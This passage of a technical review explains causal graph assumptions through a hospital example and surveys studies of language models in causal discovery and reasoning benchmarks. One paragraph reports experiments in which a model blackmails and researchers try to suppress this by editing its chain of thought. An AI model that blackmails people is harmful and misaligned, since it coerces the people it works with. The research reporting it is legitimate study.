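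The hospital's graph also assumes that no unlisted variable affects both treatment and recovery. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) says this is rarely true, and uses language models to propose double-headed arrows for hidden common causes. The assumption can fail even when a researcher sets the treatment in an experiment on a language model. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. As the price rose, demand fell in a survey of about 1,000 people, but in the model's answers it first rose and then fell.

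To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for competing products. In real shops, these prices move together for reasons such as the type of store. The researchers wanted P(purchase | do(price)), but the model treated the price as evidence about the rest of the situation, as in P(purchase | price). Adding demographic details to the prompt helped only partly. Explaining in the prompt how the experiment worked improved the results for every model they tested.

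Hidden common causes are also a problem inside the network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) builds a graph of a model's internal features. The graph is acyclic because later layers depend on earlier ones. But information from earlier layers also travels along routes missing from the graph, so the paper assumes only as an approximation that there are no hidden causes, and it does not claim to recover the complete graph.

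The faithfulness assumption rules out influences that cancel exactly. Redundancy is a more common problem in chains of thought and has a similar result. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could still reach the correct answer after the experimenters deleted or replaced an important reasoning step, because the other steps contained enough to recover it. An experimenter who tests one step at a time may therefore omit an arrow that exists. In experiments by Macar and colleagues, models wrote a deleted idea again a few sentences later. The planning sentences stood out from the rest only after the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out of the text.

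Positivity means that each kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment option. If the doctors treated every severe case, the back-door formula would need the recovery rate of untreated severe cases, but the records would contain no such patients. A language model will still produce a number. Gui and Toubia suspect that a price of zero is rare in the training data, yet their simulated shoppers answered as readily at that price as at the others.

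The last assumption is that an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options into a model's chain of thought. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from another model had almost no effect. When they let the model continue its own text many times and chose a continuation with the desired meaning, blackmail disappeared completely in some cases. They conclude that sentences from outside the model are unlike anything it would have written at that point, so it tends to ignore or correct them. The network's weights were the same in both cases, but in a graph with the variables "the reasoning expresses doubt" and "the model blackmails", the mechanism between the two depended on where the doubt came from.

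### Why a missing arrow is the strong claim

An arrow from X to Y allows X to affect Y by any amount, however small, while a missing arrow means the direct effect is exactly zero. The hospital's graph joins every pair of variables, so any table of severity, treatment and recovery would fit it. Without the arrow from severity to treatment, the graph would imply that the two are independent. The records would contradict this, since doctors treated 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

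Superfluous arrows make conclusions weaker but not false. Every SCM that fits the true graph also fits a graph with extra arrows, because a function need not depend on every input. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden confounder makes it impossible to calculate the treatment's effect exactly. Two other variables affect the outcome only through the treatment, and they help bound the effect. Under the true graph, the effect was between 0.01 and 0.41. Adding a false arrow from one of these variables directly to the outcome widened the range to −0.23 to 0.59, and a second false arrow widened it to −0.35 to 0.67. Both wider ranges contain the correct one, but they no longer show that the effect is positive.

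*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a method for dividing responsibility for an outcome among its causes and tests it on graphs in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows are corrupt. Adding false arrows made hardly any difference, but removing or reversing true ones made the results substantially worse. In simulated gene data, a score for finding the genes that mattered fell from 79 to 62 to 51 as the share of reversed arrows in the core of the network rose.

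When a language model omits an arrow because no text mentioned it, the graph assumes that the direct effect is zero, so omitting the arrow is not the cautious choice.

### Reversing one arrow

So far, severity has influenced treatment. Now suppose that the nurses recorded severity a week after treatment began, and that the treatment can make the illness severe. The arrow Z → X becomes X → Z, and severity becomes a mediator because part of the treatment's effect passes along the path X → Z → Y. The hospital must therefore not adjust for severity when it estimates the total effect, which is the raw difference in recovery rates, 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14.

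Under the new graph, the harm comes from the route through severity. The same figures now mean that treatment raises the probability of severe illness from 0.2 to 0.8, and severe illness lowers the probability of recovery by 0.4, so this route contributes 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24. The direct arrow from treatment to recovery contributes the same +0.10 as before, which makes the total effect −0.14.

| | Severity affects treatment (Z → X) | Treatment affects severity (X → Z) |
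|---|---|---|
| Role of severity | Confounder | Mediator |
| Adjust for severity? | Yes | No |
| Recoveries per 1,000 if all are treated | 700 | 580 |
| Recoveries per 1,000 if none are treated | 600 | 720 |
| Total effect of treatment | +0.10 | −0.14 |

More records would not help to choose between the two graphs, because both give the same probability for every combination of values. The first graph factorises the joint probability as P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), and the second as P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z). For severe and treated patients, for instance, P(z) P(x | z) and P(x) P(z | x) are both 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The right choice depends on when the nurses filled in the severity column. A language model that sees only the column names can only guess, because the names fit either graph.

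Reversing one arrow looks like a small mistake if graphs are compared by counting wrong arrows. Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, doubt that such counts capture the differences that matter. They compare the formulas each graph gives for the effect of each variable on every other variable. Three variables have six such effects. If the original graph is correct, the graph with the reversed arrow gives the wrong formula for four of them. It is right only about the effects of recovery on severity and on treatment, which are zero in both graphs.

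Adjusting for a collider can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that a different treatment is useless. Half of 1,000 patients receive it at random, and half of each group recover. A follow-up clinic sees everyone who was treated, for a routine check, and everyone who is still ill. It therefore sees all 500 treated patients, of whom 250 have recovered, but only the 250 untreated patients who are still ill. In the clinic's records, the recovery rate is 50% with the treatment and 0% without it. Attendance is a collider because treatment and illness both cause it, and the records condition on it by including only patients who attended.

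Adjusting for every available variable is therefore unsafe, but an analyst can avoid these two errors without knowing the complete graph. Vashishtha and colleagues show that if there are no hidden common causes, a correct causal order (a list in which causes come before their effects) is enough. The analyst adjusts for everything that precedes the treatment in that order and nothing that follows it. Here, the analyst would adjust for severity if it came before the treatment, but not for severity measured a week later or attendance at the clinic.

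### Is a guess better than a blank?

An analyst who is unsure about an arrow can guess its direction or leave it open. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options in causal foundation models, neural networks that take a table of numbers and predict an outcome under do(treatment). These networks share the transformer architecture of language models but do not process text, so the results do not show how a wrong graph in a prompt would affect a language model.

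Reuter and colleagues trained their models on 1.6 million artificial tables generated from random SCMs with up to 52 variables, none of them hidden. Along with each table, a model received a grid with an entry for every ordered pair of variables: 1 if the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second, −1 if it is not, and 0 if this is unknown. The best version used the grid to adjust the attention weights from each variable to its known causes and known non-causes, and to give each variable a summary of its place in the graph.

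In one two-variable case, the true mechanism was Y = 0.25T + noise, with normally distributed noise, so the data could not show the direction of the arrow. With a 0 in the grid, the model gave equal weight to the two directions. It predicted the correct effect when given the correct direction, but when given the wrong one, it gave the answer that would have been right if Y caused T, and it could not have detected the error from the data.

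For their main comparison, Reuter and colleagues used 100,000 samples from complex random SCMs and corrupted a growing fraction of the grid of causal relationships. In one condition they hid entries by replacing them with 0, and in the other they reversed the sign. Accuracy fell quickly and substantially with reversed entries, but only gradually with hidden ones. The researchers advise users to leave an uncertain relationship blank.

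The advice is sensible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the contrast. The training data included many grids with hidden entries and none with false ones, so the models learned to handle missing entries and rely on the visible ones. Besides reversing arrows, changing signs also turns some causes into non-causes and some unrelated variables into causes, and it can make two variables causes of each other, which no DAG allows.

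Reuter and colleagues also measured the benefit of a correct partial grid. They used data from real studies with simulated outcomes, for which the true effects are known. The grid identified the other variables as possible common causes of treatment and outcome but left the relations among them blank. These are the errors in the average effect, as a fraction of the true effect:

| Data | Without the grid | With the grid |
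|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CPS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| PSID, with fewer untreated people | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The grid helped except in PSID, where 141 people had received the treatment and 2,266 had not. When Reuter and colleagues kept only 500 of the untreated people, the grid also helped in PSID. Such an imbalance nearly violates positivity, a problem no graph can repair. Errors also remained large even with the grid. A rival model, trained only on cases where adjusting for all the other variables is correct, had an error of just 0.03 on IHDP because its training data closely resembled the test data. It did clearly worse than the models with a grid on artificial data that violated its assumption.

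A partly wrong graph can still be better than no graph. *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026) compared a model that had a partly wrong graph with a similar model that had none. The model with the graph scored 0.517 on a measure of remaining bias, and the one without scored 0.883. The graph's errors were in the confounding paths, and it still had every arrow from a background variable to the outcome.

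### Working with an uncertain graph

An analyst who leaves an arrow's direction open can calculate the answer under each graph that remains possible. Six graphs fit the hospital's records. In the three where recovery precedes treatment, the effect of treatment on recovery is zero. In the graph where severity comes first, followed by treatment and then recovery, it is +0.10. In the two where treatment comes first, it is −0.14. Knowing that recovery comes last leaves one graph with +0.10 and one with −0.14. An honest analyst would then report both figures and explain that the correct one depends on whether severity or treatment comes first. If a conclusion held in every remaining graph, the analyst could state it without such a condition.

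With more variables, there are too many graphs to list. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, ask the user which arrows are certain and which are impossible, then search the remaining graphs for the smallest and largest effect. The search avoids checking every graph by treating the uncertain arrows as adjustable numbers, with a penalty for cycles. In simulations, the resulting range contained the true effect at least 97% of the time, but was on average more than twice as wide as necessary.

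Padh and colleagues also applied the method to IHDP, a dataset from a trial of home visits to children with low birth weight. They ran the PC algorithm on the variables in different orders, without using expert knowledge, and treated an arrow as certain if it always appeared and as impossible if it never did. The estimated effect on the children's test scores lay between 2.4 and 7.2, and the true value was 4.7. The range is only weak evidence that the visits helped, because the lower limit had a standard deviation of 2.0 when they resampled the data.

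These bounds still assume no hidden confounders. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that severity does come before treatment, so the hospital's adjusted estimate is +0.10, but that wealth is a hidden confounder. Among patients of the same severity, let g be how much wealth raises the probability of recovery, with or without treatment, and let d be the share of wealthy patients among the treated minus the share among the untreated. The adjusted estimate is then the true effect plus g × d.

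If the treatment does nothing, g × d must equal 0.10. For example, wealth might raise the probability of recovery by 25 percentage points (g = 0.25), while the share of wealthy patients is 40 points higher among the treated (d = 0.40). If wealth adds only 10 points, all of the treated patients and none of the untreated would have to be wealthy. The doctors would probably have noticed such a complete split, even though they may not be able to rule out every hidden common cause.

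## Where the graph comes from

The hospital's 1,000 records could not show whether severity affects treatment or treatment affects severity, so the arrow's direction has to come from somewhere else. A causal graph can come from five sources, which establish different things.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Timing, likely mechanisms, and which variables matter | Whether the experts are right, though data can contradict a missing arrow |
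| Statistical discovery | An equivalence class, given enough data and the standard assumptions | Directions that differ within the class |
| Extraction from text | What a document presents as a cause | Whether the document is right |
| A language model's stored knowledge | What people commonly write about such variables | Whether it holds in this case, and where it came from |
| Experiments | Whether changing one variable changes another | Variables that nobody can change |

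An experiment would show which way the arrow between treatment and severity points in the hospital example. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, and nurses record severity a week later. If treatment has no effect on severity, about half the patients in each group will be severely ill. If treatment can make the illness severe, as in the second graph, about 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated will be severely ill. But such experiments are slow and sometimes unethical, whereas asking a language model costs almost nothing.

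### Claims collected from text

In *iTAG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) define extracting a causal graph from text as recovering the causal structure that the text describes, not discovering unknown causes. They had 11 trained annotators mark the direct causal links in medical, business and legal texts, and kept the links that a majority marked. The annotators' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even trained readers sometimes disagree about which causal links a text describes. A neural network trained for the task generally recovered these graphs better than GPT-5 Pro did with a prompt.

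A language model's stored knowledge is easy to collect in bulk. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a program that asks an open model for topics in a field, then for causal questions about each topic, then for short statements such as "reduced rainfall decreases river discharge". It splits each statement into a cause, a relation and an effect, and joins these into a graph. One run turned 90,016 statements from nine domains into 54,514 concepts and 57,390 relations.

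Nobody checked these relations against data or experiments. Mahadevan presents them as hypotheses for experts to explore, and compares the system to a literature review tool. Some relations, such as "part of", are not causal. The graph has about one relation per concept, so it must be very sparse. Many concepts are long phrases, such as "higher engagement rates than isolated promotional efforts", which nobody could set to a value in an intervention.

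### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Education (E) and race (R) affect occupation (O), and education and occupation affect income (I). Suppose the program is not given these relationships but has enough data to test every independence without error.

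1. **Connect everything.** The program starts with an undirected edge between every two variables, six in all.
2. **Remove edges.** It first tests each pair with nothing held fixed. Only education and race are independent, so it deletes E — R. Holding one other variable fixed separates no further pair. Race and income stay associated even with occupation fixed, because occupation is a collider between race and education, and education affects income. With education and occupation both fixed, race and income are independent, so the program deletes R — I. Four edges remain: E — O, R — O, O — I and E — I.
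3. **Orient colliders.** The program looks for two unconnected variables with a shared neighbour, and checks whether it had to hold that neighbour fixed to separate them. It separated education and race without holding occupation fixed, so occupation must be a collider: E → O ← R. It did hold occupation fixed to separate race and income, so occupation is not a collider between those two.
4. **Propagate directions.** An arrow from income to occupation would make occupation a collider between race and income, which step 3 has ruled out. So O → I. There is now a path E → O → I, and an arrow from income to education would close a cycle. So E → I.

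In this case, unlike the hospital's, the equivalence class has only one member, and data alone determine the whole graph.

In practice, independence tests make mistakes, and the later steps build on them. When Li and Russo simulated data from this graph, the tests correctly found education and race independent, but also found them independent with occupation held fixed. The two results cannot both be true if education and race are each joined to occupation by an edge. If occupation is a collider, holding it fixed creates an association between them, and if it is not, they are already associated. A version of PC that settles colliders by majority vote gave the two results equal weight and left part of the graph without directions.

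### Combining data with a model's judgement

Language models can often give the correct direction of a causal arrow when the data don't determine it, so researchers often combine the model's judgement with data. They can use that judgement as a hard constraint, a prior, a draft graph or an argument. A language model can also work through the steps of the PC algorithm in its own text, without a separate program.

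A hard constraint fixes the model's arrow before the search begins, and no data can remove it. A prior is softer. Many discovery programs search for the graph with the best score, and a prior gives a bonus to graphs that agree with the model. If the model puts the odds of an arrow at 9 to 1, graphs with that arrow start with an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2, in a Bayesian score. That advantage stays the same as records are added, while the difference in fit between a good graph and a bad one keeps growing, so enough data can overturn a wrong prior. But graphs in the same equivalence class fit equally well at any sample size, so the prior determines which of them scores higher. The data therefore cannot correct the model on the arrows that differ between those graphs, which are the arrows the analyst needed the model for.

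Li and Russo treat the results of the independence tests as arguments that may conflict. Their program ranks the results by strength and drops the weakest until the rest are consistent with some DAG. In the example above, it dropped the false result and recovered the true graph. They then add a language model, which receives the names and descriptions of the variables but no data. It lists arrows that must exist and arrows that cannot, and the program keeps only those that appear in all five attempts. A required arrow takes effect only if the tests have left an edge between the two variables, so the model can set an edge's direction but cannot add an edge.

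They tested this on 54 random graphs, with 5,000 simulated records per graph and 50 repetitions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of proposed arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows found). A perfect score is 1. The language model is Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.628 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
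| PC, majority version | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.621 |
| PC with the model's arrows as hard constraints | 0.795 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| Argumentation, data only | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| Argumentation with the model's arrows | 0.812 | 0.653 | 0.654 |

The model's arrows helped both methods, most of all on small graphs. Argumentation added less, and with 15 variables the plain hard constraints did slightly better than argumentation. One reason is that false independence results had deleted edges that the model could have oriented correctly. Once the argumentation program accepts one of the model's arrows, it also treats the arrow as a fact and drops the test results that conflict with it. Where the model's constraints were poor and the test results were good, adding the constraints lowered F1 by 0.12 on average.

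These scores are probably higher than a user would get. Another language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph, with instructions not to reveal the links. Li and Russo acknowledge that real documentation would be less informative.

*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.2 the names, descriptions and units of the variables and has it propose a whole causal graph. A program then tests every pair of variables against the data. It lists pairs that are associated although the graph implies independence, and pairs that the graph connects but that show little sign of association. GPT-5.2 revises the graph using this list, and may keep an arrow that the tests do not support.

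DMCD had the highest F1 on all three of its benchmarks. On a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, it scored 0.21, against 0.18 for PC, the best of the ten other methods. On six variables from weather stations, it scored 0.75 against 0.50. On seven datasets from the monitoring of computer systems, its smallest lead was 0.42 against 0.40 and its largest was 0.82 against 0.31. KaPatel and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and those methods did not use the descriptions. KaPatel and colleagues also give no score for the first draft, so it is unclear how much of the lead is due to the tests and how much GPT-5.2 would have achieved alone.

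*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from either a statistical program's graph or a language model's, whichever has the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is −2 ln L + k ln N, where L is the likelihood of the data under the graph, k the number of parameters and N the number of records. The language model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. The program accepts a change only if the graph stays acyclic and the BIC falls. It shows the model a list of rejected changes so that the model does not repeat them.

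With ordinary records, this veto could not correct the direction of the hospital's arrow. All six of the hospital's graphs have seven parameters and fit the records equally well, so their BICs are equal. No reversal improves the score, so the starting graph is kept. Peng and colleagues avoid such ties by including records in which an experimenter has set one of the variables. For those records, the score leaves out that variable because its usual causes no longer affect it.

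They used four published networks with 5,000 simulated records each. The table shows, for three of these networks, how many arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph. FCI is a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, and AVICI is a neural network that infers graphs from data. The last row, added for comparison, gives the score of a graph with no arrows.

| Method | Cancer (5 variables) | Asia (8 variables) | Alarm (37 variables) |
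|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 0.0 | 1.4 | 61.8 |
| FCI alone | 16.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| FCI with Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| AVICI alone | 2.6 | 3.4 | 19.4 |
| AVICI with Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| No arrows | 4 | 8 | 46 |

On Alarm, the language model alone did worse than a graph with no arrows. The veto kept out most of its errors, but the best combination improved on AVICI by fewer than two arrows, and the combination with FCI was slightly worse than FCI alone. Peng and colleagues report their largest gain for FCI on Cancer, where F1 rose from 33% to 87%, but the baseline there was very easy to beat. FCI alone had a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. Cancer has four true arrows, so FCI had proposed all 20 possible arrows, in both directions between every pair.

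### Published graphs as tests

Qwen3-32B generated the Cancer network perfectly from the names of its variables. It may have inferred that smoking causes cancer and that cancer shows up on X-rays, or it may have reproduced a graph that appears in textbooks and software packages, and the score would be the same either way. Most results in this field are ambiguous in the same way, because researchers have used the same few public networks for decades. Memorisation is clearly incomplete, though, since the model did very badly on the Alarm network, which is also public.

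Li and Russo built their 54 test graphs to reduce this problem. They generate a random graph, then search CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web, for a set of concepts whose links form the same shape. If several sets fit, they prefer one whose concepts belong together, such as virus, fever and fatigue. A model may know each link, but it is very unlikely to have seen the whole graph. Recalling single facts from the web still helps a model on this test. The test shows whether a model can assemble known links into a new graph, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can find links that nobody has written down.

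KaPatel and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmarks. It could not complete sentences from the papers that published them, nor name the papers from the lists of variables. When they replaced the variable names in the chemical plant dataset with X1, X2, etc. and removed the descriptions, F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. For the other datasets, they replaced the names but kept reworded descriptions. F1 on the weather data was 0.79, no worse than before, but it fell by about a fifth on two of the computer datasets. GPT-5.2 evidently used the meaning of the variables, and there was no sign in these tests that it was copying a stored graph.

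A specialised field is a harder test, because a model's general knowledge covers less of it. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, 2026) used two graphs that experts had drawn and checked against patients' data. One graph covers the energy that children with cerebral palsy use in walking, and the other covers how their gait changes after surgery. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for each pair of variables, whether one directly causes the other. In some runs, a retrieval program also supplied passages from more than 2,500 research papers. The researchers excluded the two papers that contain the graphs from this collection, although the model may have been trained on them.

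The passages raised the model's F1 on the energy graph from 0.55 to as much as 0.83. They lowered it on the gait graph, from 0.71 to 0.63 with the best retrieval program and to 0.48 with the simplest. The PC algorithm, run on the patients' data, scored only 0.18 and 0.24. Batool and colleagues point out that papers often report associations, indirect effects or results from different patients, none of which supports a direct arrow. More passages did not reliably help. All these scores measure agreement with experts, who presumably knew much of the same literature.

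### Should the model decide at all?

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model should not influence whether a causal graph includes an arrow or which way the arrow points, even through a prior. Its theoretical argument is that a language model computes the probability of each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model computes each variable from its parents alone. This difference proves little, because any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-word probabilities, including the distribution of texts by an author who knows the causal graph.

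Their experiments are more persuasive. Some models identified causal relations less well when a sentence mentioned the effect before the cause, especially without an explicit word such as "because". In another experiment, GPT-4 supplied priors for 14 small published networks. When its prompt contained general text from sources such as Wikipedia, most of its wrong arrows remained after the comparison with data. Carefully edited prompts produced fewer wrong arrows, but only because the researchers had put accurate causal statements into them. Wu and colleagues suspect that this also explains many favourable results in the literature.

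They also object to adding a prior to a score, since the two numbers may be on different scales. This objection does not apply to priors in general, because adding the logarithm of a prior probability to a log-likelihood is Bayes' rule. It does apply when a researcher converts a model's answers into numbers by a rule of thumb, because a "9 to 1" obtained this way may not mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

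Wu and colleagues would let the model guide the search by suggesting starting graphs, changes to try and ways to break cycles, but choose the final graph by a score computed from data. They report that this works better than both traditional programs and earlier combinations. However, guiding the search is hard to separate from deciding its result. Their program removes pairs of variables that the model rates as unlikely before the search starts, which comes close to deciding that an arrow is absent. And where several graphs tie on the score, the model's starting graph can determine the directions of the arrows, as it would at the hospital. Those ties have to be broken somehow, and it seems better to record openly that a language model did so.

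### Asking about experiments instead of running them

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the usual ways of training and prompting cannot make a model reliable at causal discovery. Each problem in their main benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists the correlations and independencies among variables with names like A and B, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. As the number of variables grows, a right and a wrong answer come to share nearly all of their text. Roy and Parbhoo treat the language model as a kernel predictor, which scores an answer by its similarity to examples. If the similarity of two answers is at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where B and κ are upper limits on the size of the predictor's weights and features. With B = κ = 1, the largest possible difference is 0.2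 for δ = 0.02 and 0.02 for δ = 0.0002.

The inequality is correct, but it applies to language models only if training barely changes their internal features, and Roy and Parbhoo concede that it might not apply to other kinds of training. They also wrongly claim in their main illustration that a chain and a fork are not equivalent, although both imply the same independencies.

Their remedy leaves the choice of graph to a separate program. The language model proposes several candidate graphs, which start out equally probable. The program then picks an informative question of the form "does B change if somebody sets A?", and the model answers it three times. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicts the majority answer by 0.9 and that of every other graph by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With two candidates, three majority answers in favour of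 the same graph raise its probability from 50% to 99.9%.

No experiment takes place, however, and all the answers come from the same model with the same list of correlations. One misunderstanding can therefore produce all three, and the program would count them as independent confirmations. The program also settles on a single graph, whereas a claim in the benchmark is correct only if it is true in every graph that fits. If the list allows both A → B → C and its reverse, it does not follow that A causes B, but a program that had settled on the first chain would answer that it does. The convergence theorem gives little reassurance. For eight candidates and an error rate of 10%, it guarantees an answer after one round with a probability of success of at least 0.2, but most models took 8 to 12 rounds in the tests.

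Compared with asking directly, the procedure nevertheless raised F1 on Corr2Cause from 34% to 93% for GLM-5.1 and from 27% to 73% for the much weaker LLaMA-7B. A LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples had reached 92%. Breaking one hard question into many small ones seems to help, whether or not the small ones count as interventions.

The results on larger graphs are much weaker evidence. Roy and Parbhoo built a test with graphs of 7 to 24 variables. On the largest graphs, GLM-5.1 with their procedure was right 80% of the time, compared with 35% for a small fine-tuned model. But the correct answer to every question is "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 100%, so the test cannot show that any method found a graph.

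A language model can also help plan real experiments. In LeGIT, an earlier system that Roy and Parbhoo describe, the model uses its knowledge of the variables to suggest which ones to intervene on, and a conventional discovery program infers the graph from the resulting data. A bad suggestion wastes an experiment but does not put a false arrow in the graph.

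## Writing down the graph before answering

The simplest way to combine a language model with a causal graph is to have the model write a graph in its own text and then answer from it. This can fail because the model may write a wrong graph, or may write a correct one and then answer without using it.

### CLadder and CausalCoT

An early prompt of this kind, CausalCoT, appeared in 2023 together with the benchmark CLadder. It has the model write out the causal graph and put the question into formal notation before calculating. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions state both the arrows and the numbers, so the model does not have to discover the graph. A CLadder-style question about the hospital would state that severity affects treatment and recovery and that treatment affects recovery. It would then give the recovery rates and the share of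 severe cases, and ask whether treatment makes recovery more likely. The model has to use the back-door formula to answer correctly.

According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), CLadder has 10,112 questions: 3,160 on association, 3,160 on intervention and 3,792 on counterfactuals. Some questions describe familiar causes. Others use absurd ones, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs, or invented words such as "zory" and "gwet", so that a model cannot rely on what it knows. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports ten types of question, including back-door adjustment, collider bias and effects that pass through a mediator.

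*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reproduces some of the published scores. With CausalCoT, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 83.4% on association but only from 62.8% to 67.5% on intervention, where a causal graph should matter more. Guessing would score about 50%, and *Compressed Causal Reasoning* (2025) found that a model with about 8 billion parameters scored 51% without special prompting.

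It is hard to tell from these scores what the graph contributed. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, object that CLadder's questions require probability calculations, so a wrong answer may come from a mistake in arithmetic. CausalCoT also gives the model extra instructions and makes it write more before answering, and either could have raised its score without the graph.

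### Claims that must hold in every graph

Corr2Cause, the benchmark on which Roy and Parbhoo tested their simulated experiments, needs no arithmetic. Jin, Liu and colleagues built it from closed systems of two to six variables (*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, 2023). Each question lists correlations and independencies, then makes a causal claim, such as that A directly causes B or that A and B have a common effect. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

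For example, if the list fits the two chains and the fork on A, B and C, the claim that A directly causes B is false, because only one of the three graphs has an arrow from A to B. If the list fits only the collider A → B ← C, the claim is true.

To produce the questions, Jin and colleagues listed every distinct DAG with up to six variables, 6,325 in all, and sorted them into 2,376 equivalence classes. The current test set has 1,162 questions, and the answer to 180 of them is yes. A model that always answered no would be right 84.5% of the time, so researchers usually report the F1 score for the yes answers instead of accuracy. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 in 2023, not far above the 20.4 that random guessing gets.

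Later prompts gave the models a procedure. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, asked one subquestion for each step of the PC algorithm and passed each answer to the next prompt. This improved the results of five models. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) had models build a kind of knowledge graph before answering, which also helped, but its authors later acknowledged that they could not tell whether the improvement came from the graph, the causal instructions or the extra turn.

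### Structured Thinking

Sun and colleagues designed their method, Structured Thinking, to separate these explanations. In the first turn, the model receives the question and instructions for the PC algorithm, reasons freely, and then fills in a form with six fields. In the second turn, it gets the form back, along with the graph in a plain-text format for drawing programs, and checks the claim against the graph. Its instructions are to look for the relevant edge, check whether the edge's direction is settled and, if not, go through every way of completing the graph.

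For most of the models, constrained decoding enforces the format. Before the model samples each token, a program rules out all tokens that would break the format. The constraint starts only after the free reasoning ends.

One test question describes five variables. Among other things, it says that A and B are independent, that B and D are independent given A and C, and that D and E are independent given A and C. The claim is that A and C have at least one common effect. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, filled in the form as follows:

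| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variables | A, B, C, D, E |
| Adjacent pairs | A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E, C–D |
| Non-adjacent pairs and what separates them | A–B (nothing needed), B–D (A and C), C–E (A and B), D–E (A and B) |
| Colliders | A → C ← B, A → E ← B |
| Directed edges | A → C, B → C, A → E, B → E, C → D, A → D |
| Undirected edges | none |

C and E are colliders between A and B because A and B are independent without holding C or E fixed. The edge between C and D must point to D, since an arrow from D to C would make C a collider between B and D, and holding C fixed helps to separate B and D. The edge between A and D must also point to D, because an arrow from D to A would close the cycle A → C → D → A. D is therefore a common effect of A and C. Every edge now has a direction, so only one graph fits, and the claim is true.

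Without the form, the same model wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning and got the answer wrong. It called A the collider on the path B → E ← A → D, although the arrows meet at E. It concluded that holding A fixed would open the path, deleted the edge between A and D to avoid a contradiction, and then found no common effect.

### The graph, the instructions and the extra turn

Sun and colleagues compared Structured Thinking with a baseline that also received an explanation of the PC algorithm but answered in one turn. Structured Thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's average F1 from 77.5 to 86.5 over three runs with different random seeds. The gains by run were 12.8, 4.0 and 10.2 points, and the smallest was not statistically significant by itself. The model improved mainly by missing fewer true claims, as recall rose from 72% to 86% while precision rose by only two points. Structured Thinking used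 about twice as many tokens as the baseline.

The other comparisons come from single runs:

| What the model did | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in one turn with PC instructions | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| Wrote a prose analysis, then answered in a second turn | 67.6 | – |
| Received the Structured Thinking instructions but wrote no form | – | 74.5 |
| Filled in the form, then answered in a second turn | 86.4 | 85.7 |

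A description of the PC algorithm is not enough to produce the gain, since the first row falls short of the last. A second turn and more computation don't explain it either, because the prose version had both and still scored below the baseline, mostly by accepting many more false claims. The model that received the instructions without having to write down a graph did no better than the baseline, so the gain doesn't come from causal vocabulary in the prompt.

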